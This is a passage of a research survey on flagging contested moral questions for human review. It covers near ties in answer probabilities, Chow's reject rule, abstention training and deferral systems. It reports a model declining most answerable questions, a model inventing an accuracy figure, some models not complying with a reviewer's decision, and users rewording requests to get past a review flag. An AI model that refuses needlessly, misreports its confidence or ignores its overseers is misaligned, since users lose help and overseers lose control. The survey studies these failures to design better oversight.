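The table shows how the model did on separate tests before and after this training.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that changed with option order, ambiguous scenarios | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Indirect replies to requests for advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Siding with whoever tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepting the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
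| Choosing the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The verdicts became steadier and the advice more direct, but the model was just as likely as before to side with the narrator and did slightly worse on fables, the only test here with an answer key. The study doesn't report answer probabilities, so it doesn't show directly that competition fell. In the earlier formula, fewer order flips could mean that c grew, b shrank, or both. If c grew on most questions, near ties would become rarer and a fixed cut-off would miss more contested cases.

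Putting four selected examples in the prompt made the original model more consistent without further training. Order flips fell to 2.1%, but the model accepted the user's framing 29% of the time. These results come from a single small model, and each version of the training ran only once, so the effect sizes may not carry over to other models.

A model's tendency to side with the narrator is a particular problem for a near-tie rule. The model could firmly tell a son that his sister is wrong to oppose their mother's wish, and just as firmly tell the sister that her brother is wrong to support it. Neither conversation would show competition between answers, but asking the model to judge the conflict from both sides would expose the contradiction.

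### Competition between lines of reasoning

If the final token only repeats the conclusion of a model's reasoning, competition should show up mainly as different conclusions in different runs.

van Nuenen and Sachdeva provide some evidence from moral questions. They gave four reasoning models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, 1,200 original and altered posts in three prompt layouts. The models' verdicts changed 19.4% of the time. So reasoning first did not lead reliably to the same verdict. But the comparison changed the layout as well as the run, and the study doesn't report how probable the verdict token was at the end of the reasoning. It can't show how much competition a final-token reading would have missed.

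A more direct test would run the same prompt 20 times for each dilemma and record the answer probabilities at the end of every run. The researcher would then compare the average entropy of those probabilities with the entropy of the 20 verdicts taken together. If the average is near zero and the entropy of the verdicts is high, the probabilities at the final token do not reflect the competition.

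The reasoning text might offer a signal that is easier to obtain. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva used a language model to label 9,831 pieces of reasoning from three of the models. It labeled 45.8% of them as re-checking a conclusion or considering another interpretation. When a model re-checked in all three layouts, its verdicts agreed across the layouts 37.9% of the time, compared with 76.2% when it re-checked in none. Different models also tended to re-check on the same posts, and they agreed with one another much less often on the posts with the most re-checking (24.6% against 81.7%).

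This suggests that a single piece of reasoning can contain information about which posts are hard to judge. A flag based on re-checking would need a separate cut-off for each model, because some re-check far more than others. QwQ-32B re-checked in 63% of its reasoning and was still the least stable of the four models. The signal is also unavailable for models that don't show their reasoning, such as o3-mini.

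### Conflict inside a model

A model could in principle represent a moral conflict internally and still give a firm answer, because the answer probabilities depend only on the gap between the logits, not on how strong each side's case is. This wouldn't necessarily be a fault, since a person can feel bound by two conflicting duties and still be sure which matters more.

In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) looked for such conflict in small open models. For each of six moral values, such as care, fairness and authority, a probe learned to separate sentences about that value from similar neutral sentences. Each probe defines a direction in the space of the model's internal activity. Further probes separated neutral text from dilemmas that set two values against each other. In one, which sets care against authority, a nurse gives a dying patient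 an unapproved painkiller because following the rules would mean hours more pain.

The study then measured how much of each dilemma direction could be built from the directions of its two values. If the dilemma direction has length 1, then

share explained = (length of its projection onto the plane of the two value directions)²

A share of 1 would mean that the two values account for the direction completely. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the average share was 0.118, compared with 0.044 for pairs of values that weren't in the dilemma and about 0.001 for random directions. The two values contributed almost equally to the explained part, with a balance of 0.486, where 0.5 is perfectly even. A model with 7 billion parameters gave similar results.

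Reblitz-Richardson interprets the balance as a sign that the models represent the conflict itself rather than a judgement that has already resolved it. The other 88% of each direction is harder to interpret. It might include something specific to moral conflict, such as the idea of a trade-off, but it probably also reflects writing style, because the dilemmas were short narratives and the single-value sentences were plain statements. Dilemmas no longer formed a separate group from single values when the study considered only the part of each direction that the six values could explain.

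These results are not yet evidence of uncertainty. Each direction describes what sets a whole group of dilemmas apart from neutral text, so it doesn't show how a model responds to any one of them. A text that involves both care and authority might produce the same balance even if the right choice is obvious, as when a nurse breaks a rule against running to reach a choking patient. The study had no such clear cases for comparison, and it didn't collect the models' verdicts on the dilemmas.

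The models had also learned only to predict text, so the results don't show how preference training would affect these patterns. Finding information with a probe also doesn't show that the model uses it to choose an answer. Reblitz-Richardson did find that removing or strengthening some of the value directions changed the text the models wrote, but didn't check whether doing the same to random directions would have a similar effect.

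Xu and colleagues came closer to linking internal conflict with answer competition, finding that their conflict scores rose modestly with the entropy of models' choices. A better test would combine the two approaches. It would pair hard dilemmas with clear cases that involve the same two values and are written in the same style, then measure internal conflict and answer probabilities for each case. If the internal measure separated hard cases from clear ones even when the model answered both equally firmly, it could find hard cases that a rule based on near-ties between answers misses.

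## Turning the signal into a rule for human review

Using any measure of difficulty to decide which cases go to a person requires a cut-off, whether the measure comes from a model's answers or its internal activity. Chow derived the standard cut-off in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) for pattern-recognition systems that could reject an input instead of classifying it.

### The classical rule

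Suppose that checking an answer costs £2 and acting on a wrong one costs £10. If the leading answer has a 90% chance of being right, acting on it unchecked loses £1 on average, so the check isn't worth its price. At 70%, acting loses £3 on average, and the check pays for itself. In general, let p be the chance that the leading answer is right, r the cost of a review and e the cost of an error. The system should defer when

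(1 − p) × e > r

or, rearranged, when

p < 1 − r/e

Here the cost ratio r/e is 0.2, so the model answers alone only when p is at least 0.8. With two options, that threshold corresponds to a logit difference of ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, and an entropy of 0.72 bits. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020) point out in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* that the rule depends only on whether p reaches the threshold, so values of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. They consider only cost ratios below 0.5. With two options, the leading answer always has at least a 50% chance, so review would never be worthwhile at a higher ratio.

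The formula holds only if the reviewer is always right. If the reviewer errs with probability q, the expected cost of a review is r + qe, and the threshold drops to 1 − q − r/e. In the example, a reviewer who is wrong 10% of the time would lower the threshold from 0.8 to 0.7.

It also assumes that all errors are equally bad. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* gives the more general rule, which is to abstain when the expected loss from answering exceeds the loss from abstaining. Suppose a review counts as a loss of 1, wrongly helping someone to die as a loss of 50, and wrongly refusing as a loss of 5. If p is now the chance that assisting is right, the system should assist without review only when p is above 0.98, refuse without review only when p is below 0.2, and send everything in between to a person. An 85 to 15 lean towards refusing then needs no review, while a 95 to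 5 lean towards assisting does, even though it is further from a tie.

*Act or Escalate?* proves that a constant bias in p shifts the effective threshold by the same amount and always raises the expected cost. If the threshold based on the costs is 0.8, a model that overstates its chances by 10 percentage points would in effect apply a threshold of 0.7.

### When no answer counts as an error

The derivation fails at its first term for the mother's request, because it needs the chance that "refuse" is the wrong answer and the logits give only the chance that the model will answer "refuse". Nobody can calibrate the second against the first without an answer key, even if the question has a right answer, as many philosophers believe. The penalty e is no easier to set, because people who regard assisting as killing will disagree with people who regard refusing as cruelty about which mistake is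 worse.

The rule can still work if a mismatch with the person in charge counts as the error. *Act or Escalate?* uses this definition, so p becomes the chance that the model has correctly predicted a recorded human choice. In its Moral Machine test, models made the same choice as the person between 39.5% and 71.4% of the time. If a mistake is treated as four times as bad as a review, as in the study's other tasks, the threshold is 75%, which no model reached. Sending every dilemma to a person would therefore have been the best policy by this measure, unless a model could distinguish its better predictions from its worse ones. This definition suits an assistant that acts for one person, but it fits the mother's case less well because the child's preference isn't the only one that counts.

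When a decision affects many people, the system could instead count objections. Let s be the share of informed people who would reject the model's answer, and e the cost of imposing a decision that they reject. The rule becomes

defer when s × e > r

At a cost ratio of 0.2, the model defers to a human whenever more than 20% of people would object. In a Pew survey, 35% of Americans said doctor-assisted dying is morally wrong, which would be enough to stop a model from approving it without human review. A survey can check s, the share who would object, but nothing can check the chance of moral error. Still, s measures opposition and should not be treated as moral truth. Machidon, who compared models with the label most annotators chose, makes the same distinction and treats that label only as a practical reference point. Answer competition is also a weak estimate of s. In the annotator studies,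 the uncertainty in language models' own answers correlated at most 0.24 with human disagreement.

A third replacement, based on MacAskill and colleagues' approach, is expected moral loss. Suppose someone has 80% credence in a view on which refusing is a moderate wrong, with a loss of 10, and 20% credence in a view on which assisting is a grave wrong, with a loss of 100. Refusing then has an expected loss of 8, and assisting 20. If a review adds a loss of 5 and would probably settle which view applies, it is worth having. This is the closest translation of Chow's rule into ethics, but it is the hardest to use because nobody knows how to read credences in moral views from logits, and the losses on different views need a common scale.

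A developer could also define an error as an inconsistent answer instead of a wrong one. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) gives AI agents dilemmas with two defensible actions and scores them on consistency rather than correctness. A rule based on this approach would send a case to a person when the model would probably change its answer. The rule needs no answer key, but it would miss any wrong answer that the model gives consistently.

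The remaining option is to ignore the costs and review a fixed share of cases, starting with those closest to a tie. How useful the reviews are then depends on how many contested questions the cases contain.

### How many reviews would be useful

In this invented example, a service receives 1,000 moral questions, 200 contested and 800 clear. Its flag marks 60% of the contested questions and 15% of the clear ones. The second column of figures shows the results for the same flag when only 50 questions are contested.

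| | 200 contested | 50 contested |
|---|---|---|
| Contested questions flagged | 120 | 30 |
| Clear questions flagged | 120 | about 143 |
| Total reviews | 240 | about 173 |
| Share of reviews on contested questions | 50% | 17% |
| Contested questions missed | 80 | 20 |

The flag is equally good in both columns, but the share of useful reviews falls from a half to about one in six. For the system to break even, reviewing a contested question must be worth nearly six times the cost of a review, instead of twice. A developer who tests a flag on a benchmark that is half dilemmas will find a much higher share of useful reviews than the service will produce in ordinary use.

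The invented example also assumes an optimistic level of accuracy for the flag. If the scores for contested and clear questions follow bell curves of equal width, a flag needs an AUROC of about 0.82 to catch 60% of contested questions while wrongly flagging 15% of clear ones. Answer entropy had an AUROC of 0.54 on contested cyberbullying comments. A flag with that AUROC would catch only about 37 of the 200 contested questions at the same false alarm rate. About 24% of the questions it sent for review would be contested, compared with 20% if the service picked questions at random.

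Having a person review a contested question may not change the decision. In *MM-SCALE* (2026), people rated how acceptable actions were in illustrated situations. They looked again at 5,284 of the 21,977 scenarios because a model's rating differed from theirs, and changed 366 of those ratings, or 6.9%. At that rate, the 120 useful reviews in the example would change about eight decisions. A new reviewer with new facts would probably change more than someone rechecking their own rating, but a service should measure this before it hires reviewers.

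### Letting the model decline

A developer can apply the cut-off from outside, by reading the logits, or give the model an option to decline. The second approach depends on the model acting on its own confidence. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models do this in four phases, using 1,000 factual questions with four options each, such as who received a particular engineering award in 2010.

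In the first phase, the model had to answer. The researchers calculated its confidence from the answer probabilities after a temperature correction fitted on another 1,000 questions. GPT-4o needed a temperature of 4.1. On a question with two options, that correction would turn a raw probability of 99.7% into 80%. A rule with a threshold of 0.8 would then flag for review many answers that don't look like near ties.

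The second phase added an option to decline and a warning that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one. GPT-4o declined to answer 56.6% of the questions. Its accuracy on the rest was 69.1%, up from 63.7% on the full set, which is a small gain for so many refusals. If it would otherwise have repeated its earlier answers, about 60% of those it withheld would have been right.

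Kumaran and colleagues then fitted a curve relating confidence to declining. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or decline at a confidence of about 77%, which would be the cutoff under Chow's rule if a review were 23% as bad as an error. But Chow's rule switches from declining to answering at a single cutoff, while the fitted curve changes gradually. According to the curve, the model would still decline about a quarter of the time at 97% confidence. Confidence was a much better predictor of declining than the question's difficulty, its subject matter, or how easily a Wikipedia search found relevant text.

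A correlation of this kind doesn't show that low confidence causes the model to decline, so in the third phase the researchers changed the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B directly. They took the model's average activity on 25 questions where it was confident and subtracted its average activity on 25 where it was hesitant. Adding this difference to the model's activity on 500 other questions reduced the share it declined from 28.2% to 7.0% at the strongest setting, while subtracting it raised the share to 66.5%.

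They attribute 67% of this effect to a shift in confidence and 26% to a change in how the model used its confidence. This split is hard to interpret because their measure of the shift includes the probability of the "decline" option itself, and the model declines exactly when that option is the most probable. They also chose the confident and hesitant questions partly by that probability. Some of the effect may therefore be a direct push towards or away from declining.

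In the fourth phase, the model had to decline whenever its confidence was below a stated threshold, and declining meant asking an all-knowing model for advice. This is the closest of the four to deferral. Raising the threshold made every model decline more, but not by the right amount. For GPT-4o, the fitted point at which it was equally likely to answer or decline was

threshold = 1.8 × confidence − 97.6

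with both in percent. If told to answer whenever it was more than 46% confident, it would still decline half the time at a confidence of 80%. By the same formula, an instruction to answer above 80% would work like a threshold of about 99%. Gemma had the opposite problem and hardly ever declined until the researchers tried 20 rewordings of the instruction and kept the most effective one.

All the questions were factual, and the models answered without reasoning first. The results show that these models can act on something like confidence in a fact, and that verbal confidence improves predictions of when they will decline to answer. They don't show that a model uncertain how to answer the mother's request would decline it. Much of the design could carry over to dilemmas, since checking whether confidence predicts declining requires no answer key. But the temperature correction does require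 an answer key, as did selecting questions for the third phase, which included only those the model had answered correctly.

### Deferral systems in 2026

Several recent systems hand cases over when a model is uncertain. In *ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026), a cheap language model chooses an agent's actions by default, and an expensive one takes over any step where the cheap model's token probabilities indicate too much uncertainty. The tasks were household chores described in text and a grid maze with a locked door. On the chores, handing over about 15% of the steps matched the success rate of using the expensive model throughout. Handing over steps based on uncertainty also worked better than handing them over at random, with every pair of models tested.

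They set the cut-off by budget, choosing the value that would have produced about five handovers per run in 100 practice runs. The signal worked better on the chosen action than on the reasoning before it. Average token entropy separated good steps from bad ones with an AUROC of 0.71 when they measured it on the action and 0.60 when they measured it on the reasoning. (GPT-5.2 judged which steps were good.)

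A risk of copying this design is that handovers may come too late. On the chores, most came after the cheap model had already gone wrong. An agent arranging the mother's care might likewise reach a near tie only after taking an irreversible step.

The benefit of a handover also varies with the task. In *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (2026), researchers sent about 10% of Jev's answers, the least confident ones, to another model. On multiple-choice knowledge questions, accuracy rose from 89.57% to 92.73%, compared with 90.22% when they sent the same number of answers chosen at random. On two tasks that involved judging the quality of texts, the gains were only 0.40 and 0.68 percentage points. Answering moral questions is more like judging texts than recalling facts, so the smaller gains are probably the better guide.

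A signal that works for one model may fail for another. In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026), Jev's confidence helped to select content decisions for review, but the confidence of a rival model, Laya, was a weak guide to which decisions were correct, even where its probabilities looked competitive overall. *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026) argues that predicting a failure accurately doesn't make the intervention effective, because whoever takes over must also do better. If the mother's request were passed to a larger model, nobody could verify that model's answer either.

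Other researchers train a model to abstain. A common scheme gives 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. If p is the probability of being right, the expected score from answering is 2p − 1, so *TIAR* (2026) notes that the model gains by answering only when p is above 0.5. A score of −4 for a wrong answer would raise the break-even point to 0.8, the threshold in the £2 and £10 example. *TIAR* instead varies the reward for abstaining according to how often the model gets a question right. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) finds that changing that reward directly controls the trade-off between accuracy and false answers. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trains a small model to follow a refusal with a clarifying question or a note on what is missing, which would be useful when a child asks for help with a dying mother.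 Each of these methods needs a grader that knows the right response. For contested questions, someone would have to decide in advance which ones deserve abstention, and the model would learn to follow that person's choices.

Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering*, trained a small text classifier with three answers: yes, no and "TBD", meaning that the evidence doesn't settle the matter. It classified 82.6% of 44,597 test examples correctly, but answered yes or no on 20% of the examples that should have been "TBD". When it wrongly answered yes, its average confidence was 74%, so a check for near ties would have missed many of these errors. The examples mostly tested whether one sentence follows from another. A yes-or-no moral question can remain open even when the evidence is complete, and this training doesn't teach a model to recognise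 that.

*Act or Escalate?* shows that models can learn Chow's rule but still need a trustworthy p. Its prompts included the accuracy of a simple prediction rule in similar cases. After training on worked examples of the cost calculation, Qwen3.5-9B made the lowest-cost choice nearly every time, including on a task it had not seen in training. When the researchers removed the accuracy figure, the model made one up, usually between 75% and 85%, and did the arithmetic correctly with it. At a cost ratio of four to one, it then chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time.

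The Moral Machine test in that study is the only moral one among these experiments, and it relied on the model's own decision to escalate, not on competition between token probabilities. *Rule-Based Moral Principles for Explaining Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) describes a system that gives a full answer with a disclaimer when uncertainty is low, a partial answer with a reference when it is medium, and a warning with a referral when it is high. These responses are based on moral principles such as precaution, but the questions need not be moral, and Atf and Lewis tested the system only on simulated scenarios. None of this work tests whether near ties between answers identify the moral questions that a person should review.

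### Other triggers

Chow's rule accounts for the stakes of a decision through the cost of an error. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version in which the cost of rejecting varies from case to case. If a mistake over the mother's request is 1,000 times as bad as the cost of a review, the confidence threshold for skipping review is 99.9%, a logit difference of 6.9. For a choice between two restaurants, a review may cost more than any mistake, so even an exact tie should go through without review. At very high stakes, the threshold is so strict that measuring confidence adds little, and it is simpler to review every case. *Managing Uncertainty in LLM-based Multi-Agent System Operation* (2026) similarly proposes a framework in which ethical considerations and high-impact decisions are among the reasons to involve a person.

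Someone or something must still estimate the stakes, and the easiest way is by topic. A rule that sends every request about ending a life to a human reviewer would have caught the firm "refuse" answers from the four models. It would also flag a student's request for help with an essay on euthanasia law and a nurse's question about hospice visiting hours. A topic list can miss hard moral choices too, since few people would think to include the question of which of two tenants to evict.

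Asking the model whether a case is contested takes little compute, but the answer depends on how the question is put. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models could recognise an ambiguous question when asked to judge it, yet almost always committed to one answer when asked to respond. A separate request to judge the case might therefore reveal doubts that don't appear in the model's answer. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite fault. It compared matched cases in which an intervention either was or wasn't necessary, and models often intervened even when they already had a justified action available. Changing how they had to write their response could also change whether they intervened.

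Disagreement between models is the trigger for human review with the most encouraging results outside ethics. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 models with people who had labelled texts for social research. In the studies with more reliable human labels, agreement between a model and a person fell from about 0.89 on clear texts to 0.66 on ambiguous ones. However, these figures measure agreement with people, not between models. A panel of models is useful only if its members also disagree with one another, and GPT-4, Claude and PaLM 2 seldom did so on ambiguous dilemmas.

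Giving the panel members different points of view may help. *Knowing When to Escalate* (2026) had several agents with different assigned perspectives review content for moderation. The pattern of their disagreement was better at identifying items that divided human annotators than the amount of disagreement alone or uncertainty in the output. Sampling several answers without different perspectives didn't give the same advantage. No human reviewers have yet used the system, so its effect on decisions and workload is unknown. For the mother's request, one agent might argue as a hospice doctor, another as a disability-rights advocate and a third as the mother's priest. They would probably disagree whatever the model's own answer probabilities were, but they might also disagree about clear questions, so a test would have to check both possibilities.

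### Showing several views instead

If the model is only advising, it could set out the main positions and leave the choice to the user. This needs no cut-off and no reviewer. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes judging such answers by two ratios:

coverage = positions in both the answer and the reference set / positions in the reference set

validity = positions in both / positions in the answer

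The reference set contains the views that people hold or regard as defensible. If it has four positions on the mother's request, and the model lists five positions, three of which are in the set, coverage is 3/4 and validity is 3/5. Measuring validity penalizes a model that raises its coverage by listing everything it can think of. Deciding who draws up the reference set is difficult, because a set that suits one community may leave out a position that another considers obvious.

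A prompt can also make a model state what is uncertain before it decides. In *Narration-of-Thought*, Cooper and Velásquez (2026) prompted models to name a protagonist, list the people affected, project consequences two steps ahead, state what was uncertain and only then decide. On 100 everyday dilemmas, the share of responses that mentioned no uncertainty fell from as much as 72% to between 1% and 24%, depending on the model. Since the prompt asked for uncertainty, the drop mainly shows that models follow the instruction. It doesn't show that they identified the right uncertainties or made better decisions.

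In a longer version of the method, three agents representing different parties debated a proposal, and all of them accepted the final version in 95% of cases in one test set. Such a debate might be useful for drafting a compromise. But the agents' agreement would be a misleading guide to whether a question is contested, because three copies of a model can agree even when the people they represent do not.

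Setting out several views works for a son or daughter who asks for advice, but not for a system that allocates kidneys, where someone has to choose a patient. It also takes more effort to use than a recommendation, and a person in distress at a bedside may not want to read through four positions.

### Objections to review

Reviewers disagree with one another. In *The Moralization Corpus* (2025), five annotators marked which of 150 passages used moral language to press a point. The two student assistants marked 23% to 24% of them, and the three more experienced annotators marked an average of 38%. People also miss moral content. An independent expert examined only posts in which Skorski and Landowska's models had found much more moral content than the human annotators had, and sided with the models in most cases. Both studies are about noticing moral language, not deciding what is right.

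A bigger panel helps little with contested questions. Suppose 55% of qualified reviewers would refuse the mother's request and 45% would assist. Two reviewers chosen at random would agree only about half the time, and a majority of three would refuse 57% of the time, hardly more often than a single reviewer. A panel meant to reduce mistakes would therefore still leave the outcome largely dependent on who happens to be on duty. This is less of a problem when reviewers can gather facts, such as whether the mother has changed her mind, because two reviewers with the same facts may agree.

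A common reply is that human review makes a decision legitimate even if it doesn't make it more correct. A doctor or a court can give reasons, hear an appeal and take the blame, and a language model can't do all of that. This seems right, but it gives little support to using near ties as the trigger for review. If the mother is entitled to have a person decide, she is entitled to it whether the model gives "refuse" 51% or 99%. Legitimacy is instead a reason to choose cases for review by their stakes or topic.

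It also requires a reviewer who could realistically decide otherwise. The 240 reviews in the invented example take 40 hours at ten minutes each. A person who has to clear them in a day will mostly approve what the model suggested, and their signature will then make it look as if a person decided. Records help others notice this. Chandrasekaran recommends storing the model version, the answer probabilities, the threshold and the final routing of every case. Storing how long each review took and how often reviewers overrule the model would also help.

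The model must then follow the reviewer's decision. In one part of *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, further instructions resolved a dilemma that had been left open. GPT-5.4 handled the open version inconsistently but always complied with the instructions that resolved it. In a scenario about a financial technology company, some Mistral, GLM and Llama models often didn't comply. The cost of review, r, should also include the harm caused by delay. A self-driving car with failed brakes has no time to ask anyone, and taking a week to review the case of a mother in constant pain means deciding to leave her in pain for that week.

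Flagging near ties also misses confident answers on grave matters, which may need review most. Dickerson and colleagues warn that models are rarely undecided about kidney allocation, which may hide morally relevant uncertainty and convey more confidence than people express. Changing the cut-off won't solve this if the model is as confident on contested questions as on clear ones. A better design would send all grave cases to a person, use competition to choose among the rest, and add a random sample of the unflagged answers. The service needs that sample to know how much its flag misses. In the invented example with 200 contested questions, 80 of the 760 unflagged answers are on contested questions, so checking 100 unflagged answers at random would find about ten of them.

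Finally, users can change the signal by rewording a request. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) gave models 100 dilemmas with and without a description of the consequences. Adding the description changed 3% to 27% of decisions, depending on the model. Some of those changes may be reasonable, since consequences matter. But a user who wants approval can keep rewording the request. If each new wording had an independent one in five chance of getting past the flag, at least one of five attempts would succeed about two times in three.

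The system can make this harder by writing its own neutral versions of a request, averaging the logit differences over them, and keeping a flag for the rest of the conversation once any version has triggered it. These measures require several extra model calls per question and produce more false alarms. They also don't stop someone from leaving out the fact that matters, for example by asking about a safe dose of morphine without mentioning the mother. Topic and stakes rules have the same weakness, because they also depend on what the user chooses to reveal.
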